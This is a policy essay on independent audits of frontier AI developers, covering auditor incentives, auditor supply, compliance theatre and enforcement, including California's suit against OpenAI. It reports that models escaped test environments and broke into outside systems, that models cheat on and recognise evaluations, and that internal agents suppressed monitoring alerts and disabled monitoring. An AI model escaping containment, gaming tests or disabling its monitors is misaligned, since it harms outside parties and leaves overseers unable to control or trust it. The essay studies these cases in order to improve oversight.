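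Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot in smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The improvement remained when the economists compared the same auditors working under both systems, so it did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

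Emissions from plants in the treatment group then fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the control group, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The reductions came mostly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment in its rules.

The economists introduced several changes together, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of random assignment. Still, it shows that auditors who seem incompetent may be able to report the truth once they no longer depend on the company they audit.

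### What could carry over to AI

A regulator could copy the payment rules directly, because a fixed fee from a central fund works the same way for an AI developer as for a dye factory. Rechecking may even be easier. A factory's emissions can change between visits, but a developer can store the exact version of the model that the auditor tested, and a second team can run the same test on it months later. In the example of Tarn's auditor, if rechecks raised the chance of exposure from 2% to 20%, the expected cost of a soft report would rise from $200,000 to $2 million.

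A recheck is much less useful if the test is bad. The technicians in Gujarat compared a reading with a physical quantity that had a legal limit. Nobody can measure the true risk that a model will help cause an epidemic, so an agency cannot easily pay auditors for estimating it accurately. If a second team confirmed the result of Tarn's old virology quiz, the agency would reward the auditor for accurately reporting a useless number. Paying auditors a bonus for finding serious flaws that others confirm might work better, although it could encourage them to exaggerate small ones.

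Gujarat also differs in having had hundreds of plants and enough auditors for a lottery to make sense. Only a handful of frontier developers need audits, and few evaluators can test for a particular risk. If three organisations are qualified to test for biological risks, but one designed Tarn's safeguards and another is fully booked, the lottery can pick only the third.

Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants, which gave them a reason to care whether a report was accurate. The European Commission can similarly fine a provider or restrict its model. In California, a more honest audit under SB 813 might change nothing, because the company can keep the audit private and the state cannot order the company to fix any problems.

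### Comparing the payment and selection rules

| Rule | How it reduces the pressure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A harsh report no longer costs the auditor the client | Needs several qualified auditors without conflicts of interest |
| Pooled fees | The company cannot withhold or cut the auditor's fee | Does little if the company still chooses the auditor |
| State payment | The auditor needs no money from the industry | Budget cuts and political pressure |
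| Rotation | One client is worth less to the auditor | The auditor leaves just as it gets to know the company |

Random assignment most directly addresses the conflict of interest that arises when companies choose their own auditors, because it leaves a company almost no influence over the choice. It also gives the company less control over which outsiders see its secrets. An agency could let companies object for specific reasons, such as an auditor's ties to a competitor, but a company with unlimited objections could in effect choose its own auditor.

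Under a pooled system, developers would pay into a common fund according to a formula. A levy of 0.05% of revenue would cost a company with $20 billion in revenue $10 million a year, and one with $500 million $250,000. Larger companies would therefore help pay for audits of smaller ones. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, Anthropic suggested pooled or government funding in its June 2026 policy framework to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. If the industry ran the fund, developers could still collectively put pressure on auditors, so a public body should probably control it.

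California's panel proposed a surcharge on the fees that companies pay to auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a public computing service, rather than to the auditors. Companies would owe the state more if they bought a better audit. A 10% surcharge would add $50,000 to the price of a basic $500,000 audit and $200,000 to that of a thorough $2 million one. A levy on revenue would avoid this problem.

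If the state pays auditors, they do not depend on the industry for money, but they do depend on politicians, who may want a leading domestic company to succeed or may cut the budget. Taxpayers also bear the cost, although the companies create the need for audits. If a public body instead pays auditors from a levy on the companies, the companies bear the cost and the auditors depend less on politicians.

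Rotation is the easiest rule to add to existing laws. If Tarn's auditor had to leave after one more year, V would fall from $1 million to $200,000. A harsh report would then cost the auditor $100,000 on average, less than the $200,000 expected cost of a soft one. But Tarn would still choose the next auditor, and an auditor known for harsh reports might struggle to find other clients among so few developers. An auditor also needs months to learn how a frontier company works, and annual rotation would waste much of what it learned.

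The most promising combination is for a public agency to collect a levy, assign auditors for fixed terms of perhaps three years, and have a second team recheck some of the work. Three years would give an on-site assessor time to understand the company. The agency could draw lots where enough auditors are available and otherwise choose the best auditor who has no conflict of interest. Even if officials made the choice, pleasing Tarn would not help an auditor get hired again, as long as Tarn could not influence the officials.

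### Competence to run a test safely

An independent auditor can still cause harm if it fails to contain the models it tests. In 2026, setup mistakes in cybersecurity evaluations let AI models out of their test environments, and some models broke into real companies' systems. The Governor of California refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Leading developers and Britain's AI Security Institute were among the organisations whose tests harmed outsiders, so a good reputation does not guarantee that an evaluator can contain a model.

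Designing a difficult hacking test and keeping it contained take different skills. Testers may build an excellent imitation of a bank's network but forget to block one route to the internet. A model told to break into the bank may then find the real bank, especially if the testers gave the imitation a real company's name or web address.

Small error rates add up over many evaluations. Suppose evaluators leave a dangerous gap in one evaluation out of 200, and the model always escapes through it. Over 200 evaluations, the chance of at least one escape is 63% (1 − 0.995^200). If live monitoring stops nine out of ten escapes before they do damage, the chance of at least one harmful escape falls to about 10% (1 − 0.9995^200). This assumes that the monitoring fails independently of the network, which is probably false if the same tired engineer set up both the network and the alarms.

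California's laws address containment only indirectly. AB 1405 requires an audit team to have the necessary skills, and SB 813 requires the agency to consider cybersecurity lapses when deciding whether to suspend an IVO, which is after the accident has happened. It would be better to examine containment before designation. The agency could ask applicants to show that their test systems block all outside connections except those on a short list, and that someone monitors the tests as they run and can stop them without asking the client. It could also give applicants a test network with a hidden gap and see whether they find it before they start a harmless practice model.

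The AI Office could score containment as part of evaluation skill. Containment should count for more in a cybersecurity test than in a written chemistry test, because a model that only answers questions has no tools to attack anyone with.

### Does licensing favour incumbents?

Licensing can protect established firms from competition. A large accounting firm already has lawyers, archives and conflict-of-interest procedures, while a new group of five excellent researchers would have to acquire them. Registration fees may add to the burden. AB 1405 limits them to the reasonable cost of running the scheme, but if that cost were $2 million a year and only 20 auditors registered, splitting it equally would mean a fee of $100,000 each. The special treatment of accountants could also attract firms that are experienced in auditing but know very little about AI.

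Established developers may benefit too, since they can afford the auditors' prices and will send engineers to the working groups that advise on the criteria. BSA, a software industry association, opposed SB 813, arguing that a state framework was premature while the field was still developing and that the bill did not do enough to ensure that IVOs would be competent and credible. Stricter checks on competence would help address the second objection but make it harder for new auditors to enter.

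Supporters of public designation reply that the present system also favours incumbents. A developer that can hire any auditor will usually hire one it already knows, and a newcomer has no neutral way to prove that it is better. A public designation could provide one. SB 813 lets academic institutions and nonprofits apply, and it doesn't prevent anyone else from offering assessments. AB 1405 requires auditors to register but not to pass an entrance exam.

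This reply will be weaker if the legislature makes IVO audits mandatory, because an auditor without a licence would then lose most of the market. The state could limit the damage by licensing auditors for one kind of risk at a time, so that a small biology group would not need to know how to test for cyberattacks. It could also judge applicants by a practical test instead of their years in business, and charge small organisations lower fees. Anthropic's framework suggests funding for new evaluators, and a levy on developers could provide the money. Containment and secure storage requirements should be the same for everyone, since a small evaluator's mistake can do as much harm as a large one's.

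## Whether there are enough auditors

A regulator can register, score or assign auditors only if enough of them exist. Large firms could probably staff the yearly compliance audits that Illinois will require from 2028. Far fewer people can find out whether a frontier model would help someone make a virus or would deceive its developer. The demand for them depends mostly on how long each test should take.

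### Who does the work now

A few small organisations do most of the outside testing for catastrophic risks. METR, one of them, listed 25 technical and seven operations staff on its website in November 2026, besides its leadership and policy team. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* counted 20 people in the whole organisation in March 2024. METR's funding has grown much faster than its staff. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

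AVERI is smaller. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by its launch in January 2026, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years. The full budget is about $464,000 per person per year. Brundage said then that AVERI did not want to conduct audits itself, but by late August it had run a private test of Google's Gemini, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Encryption hid AVERI's questions from Google and Google's weights from AVERI. AVERI gave Google a small confidential report and published no safety score, so the trial did more to demonstrate a method than to increase the supply of audits.

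| Organisation | Work on frontier models | Size and funding |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Agents' abilities; loss of control | 25 technical and 7 operations staff, plus leadership and policy; $71 million in commitments |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage by models | Six people at OpenAI for four months |
| Transluce | Quality of developers' alignment tests | One six-week assessment at OpenAI, with about eight more weeks planned |
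| AVERI | Audit methods and standards | $7.5 million raised towards $13 million for 14 staff |
| Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Anthropic's safeguards and models | Anthropic pays for its work |
| AISI and CAISI | Cyberattacks and other national security risks | Government bodies |

Apollo Research's *About Apollo* reports that Apollo ran evaluations for all the major laboratories in 2025, so its customers compete for the same few people. Governments compete for them too. METR has a contract to advise the EU's AI Office on loss of control and receives funding from AISI. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* reports that the Office has also offered €9 million for outside help in six lots, five of them for particular kinds of risk. That averages €1.5 million per lot, which would pay for only a small team. The 60 members of the Office's Scientific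 Panel are advisers, not full-time testers.

Attendance at the AI Office's workshops gives another rough count. More than 70 organisations took part in a workshop on evaluating models in December 2024, according to the European Commission, while experts from only 19 organisations attended one on evaluators' qualifications in July 2026. The figure of 19 may be too high, because the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) let applicants qualify with prominent papers on governance instead of experience in testing. The figure may also leave out competent firms that did not apply.

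### An estimate of demand

The yearly demand for capability testing is roughly

developers × models per developer × risk areas per model × evaluator-weeks per area

where an evaluator-week is one person's work for one week. About ten companies received the AI Office's safety questions in August, so ten is a reasonable number of developers. Suppose each releases three models a year that need outside testing for the Code of Practice's four risks, and that three people spend the Code's 20 business days on each risk. That makes 12 evaluator-weeks per area and a total of

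10 × 3 × 4 × 12 = 1,440 evaluator-weeks

An evaluator who spends 40 weeks a year on tests could do 40 tests, so the work needs 36 people. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Low | Central | High | Total evaluator-weeks, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 5 | 10 | 30 | 720 to 4,320 |
| Models per developer per year | 1 | 3 | 17 | 480 to 8,160 |
| Risk areas per model | 2 | 4 | 5 | 720 to 1,800 |
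| Evaluator-weeks per area | 3 | 12 | 104 | 360 to 12,480 |

The total depends most on the time spent per risk area, even though the high estimate for the number of models assumes a separately tested upgrade every three weeks. Three evaluator-weeks means three people working for one week, which is about as long as Apollo and AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The figure of 104 evaluator-weeks comes from Apollo's work at OpenAI, where six people are spending four months studying only one kind of risk. Testing every model that thoroughly would take 312 people, more than 12 times METR's listed technical staff.

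The central estimate of 36 people is probably too low. It assumes a pace at which 25 people would finish about 42 tests in half a year. Between March and August 2026, METR published six assessments of companies or their models, going by its *Featured Research* and its separate evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of these assessments were broad, and METR's staff also built benchmarks and did research, but evaluators always have to do some of that work.

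Tests may also take longer as models cheat more and learn to recognise evaluations, a problem that former METR researcher Lawrence Chan raised in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). In August, Transluce reported that models gave more cautious answers when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employee, though the effects were small on average. Evaluators who have to rule out such behaviour must do more than quickly run a benchmark.

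Evaluators could save time by assessing companies instead of individual models. METR did this in its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls periodic company assessments much more promising for evaluating misalignment than the usual assessment of one model at its release. If two company assessments a year replaced three model tests of the same length, demand for misalignment evaluators would fall by a third.

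Yearly totals also hide queues. Spread evenly, 36 people would leave nine for each risk, enough for three tests at a time. If five developers released models in the same month, two would have to wait or accept a rushed test, and idle cybersecurity testers could not fill in for the virologists. (A signatory of the Code can go ahead without an external evaluation if its search for an evaluator fails.)

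### Compliance auditors and capability testers

An Illinois auditor will mostly work with records and interviews. Accounting and consulting firms do similar work for banks and manufacturers every year, and each of the four largest accounting firms employs hundreds of thousands of people. Someone who tests a model's abilities must write software that brings out the model's best performance, notice when it cheats, and know enough about viruses or computer networks to judge its answers. Few accountants have those skills, and many excellent testers have never written an audit opinion.

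Demand for compliance audits also grows with the number of companies, not the number of models they release. If ten companies each needed five auditors for 12 weeks, the total would be 600 weeks of work, or 15 people working full-time. A large audit firm could reassign 15 people much more easily than METR could hire 15 researchers.

These auditors would still need some technical help. The Illinois law calls for experience "employing or contracting with" people with expertise in frontier model safety, so an accounting firm could hire a specialist for each audit. Ten specialists working 12 weeks each would equal only three full-time jobs. Brundage suggested "dream teams" drawn from an audit firm, a company that tests network security, an AI safety nonprofit and perhaps a university. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also recommends subcontracting and consortia.

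Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues for a much higher standard. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports his view that an audit team must match the development team role for role. This makes sense for an AAL-3 audit of a whole company, but an auditor checking whether Tarn published a report within 30 days doesn't need a colleague who designs training runs.

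### CCIA's objection and the usual reply

On 5 June 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association, asked Governor Pritzker to veto the Illinois bill. In its letter, CCIA (2026) argued that "no credible or standardized ecosystem currently exists" for such audits. It pointed out that auditors had no widely recognised certification, licensing or oversight, and warned that the audits could become "process for process's sake". CCIA wanted Illinois to follow Virginia, which ordered a study of whether a system of independent verification organizations would be feasible.

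Supporters of mandatory audits reply that a legal duty with a delayed start creates a market for audits. Illinois left about 18 months between the governor's signature and the first possible audits. Firms can hire and train people in that time because they know that clients will be required to use auditors. *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025) made a similar case for compulsory external assessments in the EU, which it expected to expand capacity and lower costs. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that METR, Apollo, SecureBio, security companies and major audit firms already had much of the expertise and lacked only a system requiring them to use it.

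CCIA's proposal is also circular. If nobody has to hire an auditor, few firms will train any, and a study of the market will find few auditors.

NetChoice (2026), another trade association, argued in its own veto letter that a delayed start did not answer its objection, because the bill defined no audit method, no certification for auditors and no way to develop the missing standards. The two letters share a sentence almost word for word, so they are not independent assessments of the market. NetChoice has a point, because a start date can attract auditors without getting them to agree on what counts as a good audit. Illinois created neither the accreditation programme nor the nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards that Brundage and his co-authors propose.

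### What happened with online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is a recent precedent. It requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content, and to undergo independent audits every year. Soder and Oueslati note that the field of assessors was young there too, and Cooley compares the Illinois audits with the Act's.

The platforms found auditors and published their first reports in late 2024, about two years after the law entered into force. Accounting firms such as EY and KPMG did many of the audits. This precedent supports the reply to CCIA on the number of auditors. But most of the auditors came from an established profession that moved into a new subject, so the precedent is weak evidence on whether a mandate can produce virologists who know how to test AI models.

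Europe's experience with platform audits also supports NetChoice. The European Commission adopted detailed rules for those audits in October 2023, before the first reports were due, but no Illinois agency has the job of writing such rules. The auditors did produce reports, but this does not show that they could answer the hardest questions, such as how much a recommendation algorithm harms its users.

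### Staff, clearances and computing

Money alone will not solve the shortage of capability testers. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said METR struggled to hire researchers because of a lack of talent, not funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR's job advertisements offered up to $503,000 a year. At that salary, $71 million would pay for about 141 years of one researcher's work, if METR could fill the jobs.

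Developers want to hire the same people and can offer them more. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) describes outside experts in economics and philosophy moving to AI companies, where an entry-level economist at Anthropic can earn nearly three times the median professor's salary. The companies also let them see work that outsiders can't. Embedded evaluations could make that access less of a reason to leave, since they let people study unreleased models without joining the developer. Evaluators also recruit from one another, which doesn't increase the total number of evaluators. For example, Ryan Greenblatt, who examined the Hugging Face attack for Redwood Research, is now listed on METR's staff page.

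The need for security clearances further shrinks the pool of qualified evaluators for nuclear risks and some biological ones. In the United States, a government body has to sponsor an evaluator's clearance, and normally only citizens qualify. A biology team with two Americans and three foreign researchers might have only two people who could read the classified part of a test.

Computing can cost as much as staff. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. At that price, the 120 tests a year in the central estimate above, one for each risk and model, would cost $48 million. Most would probably cost much less, since few tests produce so many transcripts to read. Even at $40,000 each, the total would be $4.8 million, more than a third of METR's contributions in 2024. Small evaluators therefore need free access from developers or a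 public source of computing power.

### Conflicts that exclude experienced people

The firms with the most staff often have other business with developers. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, but the two companies already ran a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. That rule would bar Accenture from being embedded at Anthropic if the joint business counts as significant. Apollo could eventually face the same problem, because it is developing a tool for monitoring AI agents that a developer it assesses might buy.

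Nonprofits differ in which donations they refuse. METR accepts none from employees of frontier AI companies, while AVERI has accepted donations from current and former employees below executive level. AVERI's funders also include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes standards that auditors check compliance with. METR's rule protects its independence better but excludes some of the donors who understand the work best.

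Former employees are especially useful auditors because they know where a company keeps its records and which shortcuts engineers take. Brundage and his co-authors want cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between the industry and auditing. How much expertise this would keep out of auditing depends on how the rule defines a conflict of interest. A former OpenAI engineer barred only from auditing OpenAI could immediately audit any of the other nine developers in the estimate. If she were barred from auditing the whole industry for a year, her knowledge of how developers train models might be out of date by the time she could start.

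## When audits become a formality

Even if there are enough auditors, an audit can meet every legal requirement without changing the risk or what anyone knows about it. This is compliance theatre. A favourable result does not by itself show that an audit was theatre, because people still learn something about the company from an audit that could have found a serious problem and didn't.

Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that Tarn's model is dangerous. A harmless model always passes Tarn's test, and a dangerous one passes 95% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is

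(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 1) ≈ 19%

The officials have learned almost nothing. If dangerous models passed only 30% of the time, a pass would lower the chance that the model is dangerous to about 7%.

### Four ways to learn nothing

An audit can become theatre in four ways:

- The company writes the criterion and leaves out the real danger.
- The test is too easy, like Tarn's old virology quiz.
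- The auditor notices a problem but plays it down.
- The auditor reports the problem, but nobody has to do anything about it.

An audit has to avoid all four to reduce a risk. If it has a 70% chance of avoiding each one, it has a 24% chance of leading to a fix (0.7^4). If one of the chances is zero, improving the other three won't help.

The remedies for lenient auditors and easy tests also differ. Assigning auditors at random, as in the Gujarat experiment, makes leniency less likely but does not make an easy test harder. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) give the best-known example of a lenient auditor, Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. A better accounting standard would not have removed its financial reason to ignore them.

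A company learns something from an audit report the first time, even if everyone then ignores it, but nobody learns anything more when the auditor repeats the same finding every year.

### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 has required independent bias audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Employers must commission an audit every year, publish the results and tell applicants that they use the software. Like the Illinois law on frontier AI, it requires an outside auditor and a public report but sets no pass mark for the system.

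The audits compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers only to report the ratio and gives no guidance on what to do if it is low.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 published audits and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

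The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used hiring software, and others may have decided that theirs didn't count. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, depending on how they describe their own decisions. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The study calls this "null compliance" because outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a breach.

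The published results looked reassuring, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. An employer has a financial reason to withhold a bad ratio, because it could be evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, which might cost far more than the city's maximum penalty of about $547,500 a year.

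Selective publication can make published audits very unrepresentative. Suppose 100 employers have good ratios and 100 have bad ones, and 20 of the first group publish their audits but only one of the second does. About 95% of the published audits will be good, although half of the employers have bad ratios.

In the published audits, employers also left out 20% of the ratios because the groups were too small, and most of the missing ratios concerned Indigenous people. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules largely leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list the reliability of the data as a problem. They work for a firm that developed software for these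 audits, so they know the process well but also have a product to promote.

### The state's review of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance checks.

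The Comptroller's staff also rechecked 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, while the city had found one, according to a vendor's guide, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city had particular trouble spotting breaches when employers had neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit, according to the Comptroller's press release, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). This is a serious flaw in a system that relies on complaints, because applicants cannot complain about software they don't know about.

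The law did change some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some stopped using hiring software altogether, even without enforcement. One company told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. It is less clear whether applicants benefited, since a manager who replaces the software may be just as biased and doesn't need an audit. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) concludes that the law appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed employers' behaviour.

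Frontier developers will find it harder to argue that a law doesn't cover them. Compute and revenue thresholds leave less room for interpretation than a test based on how much weight a manager gives to a score. Officials will also notice if one of about ten companies has no audit. But a developer in Illinois still writes the framework it has to follow, and the law doesn't require it to carry out the auditor's recommendations.

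### Europe's audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act does more to make companies respond. Under Article 37, an auditor can give a very large online platform a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative opinion. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor must recommend specific changes. The platform then has one month to adopt a report on how it will make them. It can reject a recommendation, but must explain why and describe what it will do instead.

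Auditors can easily check whether a platform has a working complaints form, but they find it much harder to judge whether its measures against risks such as election disinformation are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", as the Act requires. There is no agreement on how much disinformation an effective measure should remove, or on how to estimate what would have happened without it. An auditor who uses the platform's own target as a benchmark has the same problem as the Illinois auditor with Tarn's quiz.

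The Act lets auditors decline to give an opinion if they explain why, and in the first round they did so for some duties because they lacked benchmarks. An explained refusal is more useful than a favourable opinion based on a guess, since it shows regulators which standards are missing. But if auditors give the same explanation every year and nobody writes the standard, that part of the audit becomes a formality.

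In their follow-up reports, the platforms list the changes they promised to make, and the next auditor can check whether they made them. The reports are weaker evidence that users are safer, because a platform could make every promised change, such as rewriting a notice or documenting a procedure, without anyone measuring whether users saw less illegal content.

### What developers do with outside findings

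Outside testers have reported problems with frontier models for years, which provides some direct evidence of how developers respond. In November 2026, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports published since March 2023 and identified 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86%, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response that it attributed to the finding, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model.

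Governments did little more. The researchers found that 40 of 211 safety-related findings had a documented influence on policy, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% includes cases where a developer fixed a flaw quietly or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator, because neither counts as a documented response. The share of findings that companies ignored is therefore probably lower, perhaps much lower. But outsiders can't tell a quiet fix from no fix, and neither can an evaluator who no longer has access to the model.

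*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examines 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models, and finds that developers ran 68% of them without outside evaluators. Some of the outside evaluators received funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate.

### The case for flexible mandates

The main argument for a flexible mandate is that it creates records. A company that must write a framework, log its tests and name the people who approved a release leaves evidence that an auditor, a court or a later investigator can use. Even the log of a bad test, such as Tarn's quiz, would be useful evidence.

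A legal duty also makes false statements risky. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) notes that companies face no enforceable punishment for departing from the voluntary risk assessment framework under federal Executive Order 14409. The state laws can penalize a company that lies about its tests, but the company pays the fine, and $1 million may not worry the executive who approved the statement. Since 2002, the chief executives of American listed companies have had to personally certify their companies' accounts, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. A similar rule for safety reports would give executives a stronger reason to read them carefully.

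Standards may also need a mandate before they can mature. American companies had to publish audited accounts from the 1930s, but the accounting profession adopted formal auditing standards only in the late 1940s. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that legislatures struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones quickly enough. They also warn that relying too heavily on industry for the standards leaves private companies to make decisions that belong to the public. AVERI endorsed the Illinois bill, according to MINT Research, although its founders want much deeper audits.

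These are good reasons to start with a flexible law, but weak reasons to leave it unchanged. Early financial auditors could count a company's cash, but AI auditors have nothing comparable to check. If nobody is responsible for improving the tests, companies may spend ten years refining their paperwork for bad tests.

### How to tell learning from theatre

The share of favourable opinions will not soon show whether audits have become a formality. If ten companies had their first Illinois audits and each had a 26% chance of an unfavourable opinion, all ten would still get favourable opinions about 5% of the time (0.74^10). Ten favourable opinions could therefore reflect good behaviour, lenient auditors or easy criteria.

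Rechecks would provide better evidence of whether audits work. If a second team regularly finds serious problems that the first team missed, as the Comptroller's staff did in New York, the original checks are not working. A regulator could also give auditors invented company records with a few planted faults, such as a release approved before its safety test had finished, and count how many of the faults they find.

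Researchers could also follow each finding to see whether the company made a change, whether someone else confirmed that it worked, and whether the same fault returned the next year. The Belfer Center's figures provide a baseline. If the share of significant findings that received a specific, documented response rose from 14% to 60% after a law took effect, the law probably helped, though companies might only have become better at documenting what they already did.

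Serious incidents are a stricter test of audits, because investigators can check the last audit report against what went wrong. If the audit did not cover the weakness, its criteria were too narrow. If it covered the weakness and found nothing, the test or the auditor failed. If the auditor reported the weakness and the company did nothing, the law needed stronger consequences. A public body should publish this comparison after every major incident, since neither the company nor its auditor has much reason to do so.

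### What should follow a failed evaluation

Bogen told Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that outside testing needs measurement standards, a way to tell the relevant outsiders about failed checks, mandatory fixes and a clear division of responsibilities. She warned that without them, evaluations could become "a checkbox exercise". Her list addresses most of the ways an audit becomes a formality, but it does less to address lenient auditors. A September CDT paper she co-wrote does warn about capture, according to Broadband Breakfast.

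Lawmakers can attach four main consequences to a bad result.

| Consequence | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Customers, insurers and courts can react | The people at risk may not be customers |
| Duty to fix | The company has to respond to the finding | It may repair only the examples in the report |
| Suspension | Limits exposure while the company looks for a fix | A false alarm is expensive |
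| Penalty | Makes neglect costly | Can encourage companies to choose easy tests |

**Publication** is the cheapest of these, but New York's experience suggests that it does little if readers can't find the report or act on it. It is also poorly suited to catastrophic risks. A job applicant can avoid an employer that uses biased software, but people can't protect themselves from an epidemic by giving up a chatbot. Publication still helps if the report reaches an insurer or regulator with some power over the company.

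A **duty to fix** needs a deadline and a retest with new material. Suppose an evaluator finds 20 prompts that get past Tarn's filters. Tarn could block those 20 in an afternoon and pass the same test the next day. The evaluator should keep some successful prompts secret and write new ones for the retest. Patricia Paskov of AVERI told NPR about a similar cycle, in which developers test a model, fix it and test it again before deciding whether to release it. For some problems, such as a model that deceives its testers, nobody may know a reliable fix.

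In those cases the developer may have to suspend the release, or restrict it to users who need the model and can control it. Officials should reserve these measures for severe risks, because evaluations also produce false alarms. If a harmless model has an independent 5% chance of failing each of four tests, it has a 19% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95^4). A quick second test by another team would catch many of these errors. A ban on release doesn't prevent a dangerous model from causing harm inside the company, so the power to suspend has to cover internal use too. The European Commission can already restrict a model's availability on the market, but no American state has an equivalent power under its frontier AI law.

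Penalties work best when they punish concealment and delay. If Tarn had to pay $10 million whenever a test found a dangerous ability, it could save that money by choosing tests that find nothing. If it instead had to pay for hiding the result or missing the deadline for a fix, thorough testing would cost it less than evasion.

The most sensible arrangement combines all four. A company would report a serious finding to the regulator at once and publish it without details that help attackers. It would then have a fixed period to fix the problem and pass an independent retest. If the danger was severe, it would suspend use of the model in the meantime. It would pay a penalty if it hid the finding or ignored the deadline.

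### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an incident, not a failed outside evaluation. The case centres on the July attack on Hugging Face, which Attorney General Rob Bonta called "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI tested its models, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). METR had reported cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol a month before the attack, but that report did not lead to a lawsuit.

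Bonta claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. He also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a considerable number of people. Both claims rely on general laws that California could have used without any AI statute. No court has ruled on either claim yet.

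Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. The company told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The complaint also cites OpenAI's October report that internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

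California wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. But a court might count misleading statements separately and reach a much larger total. The state's other requests matter more. It wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

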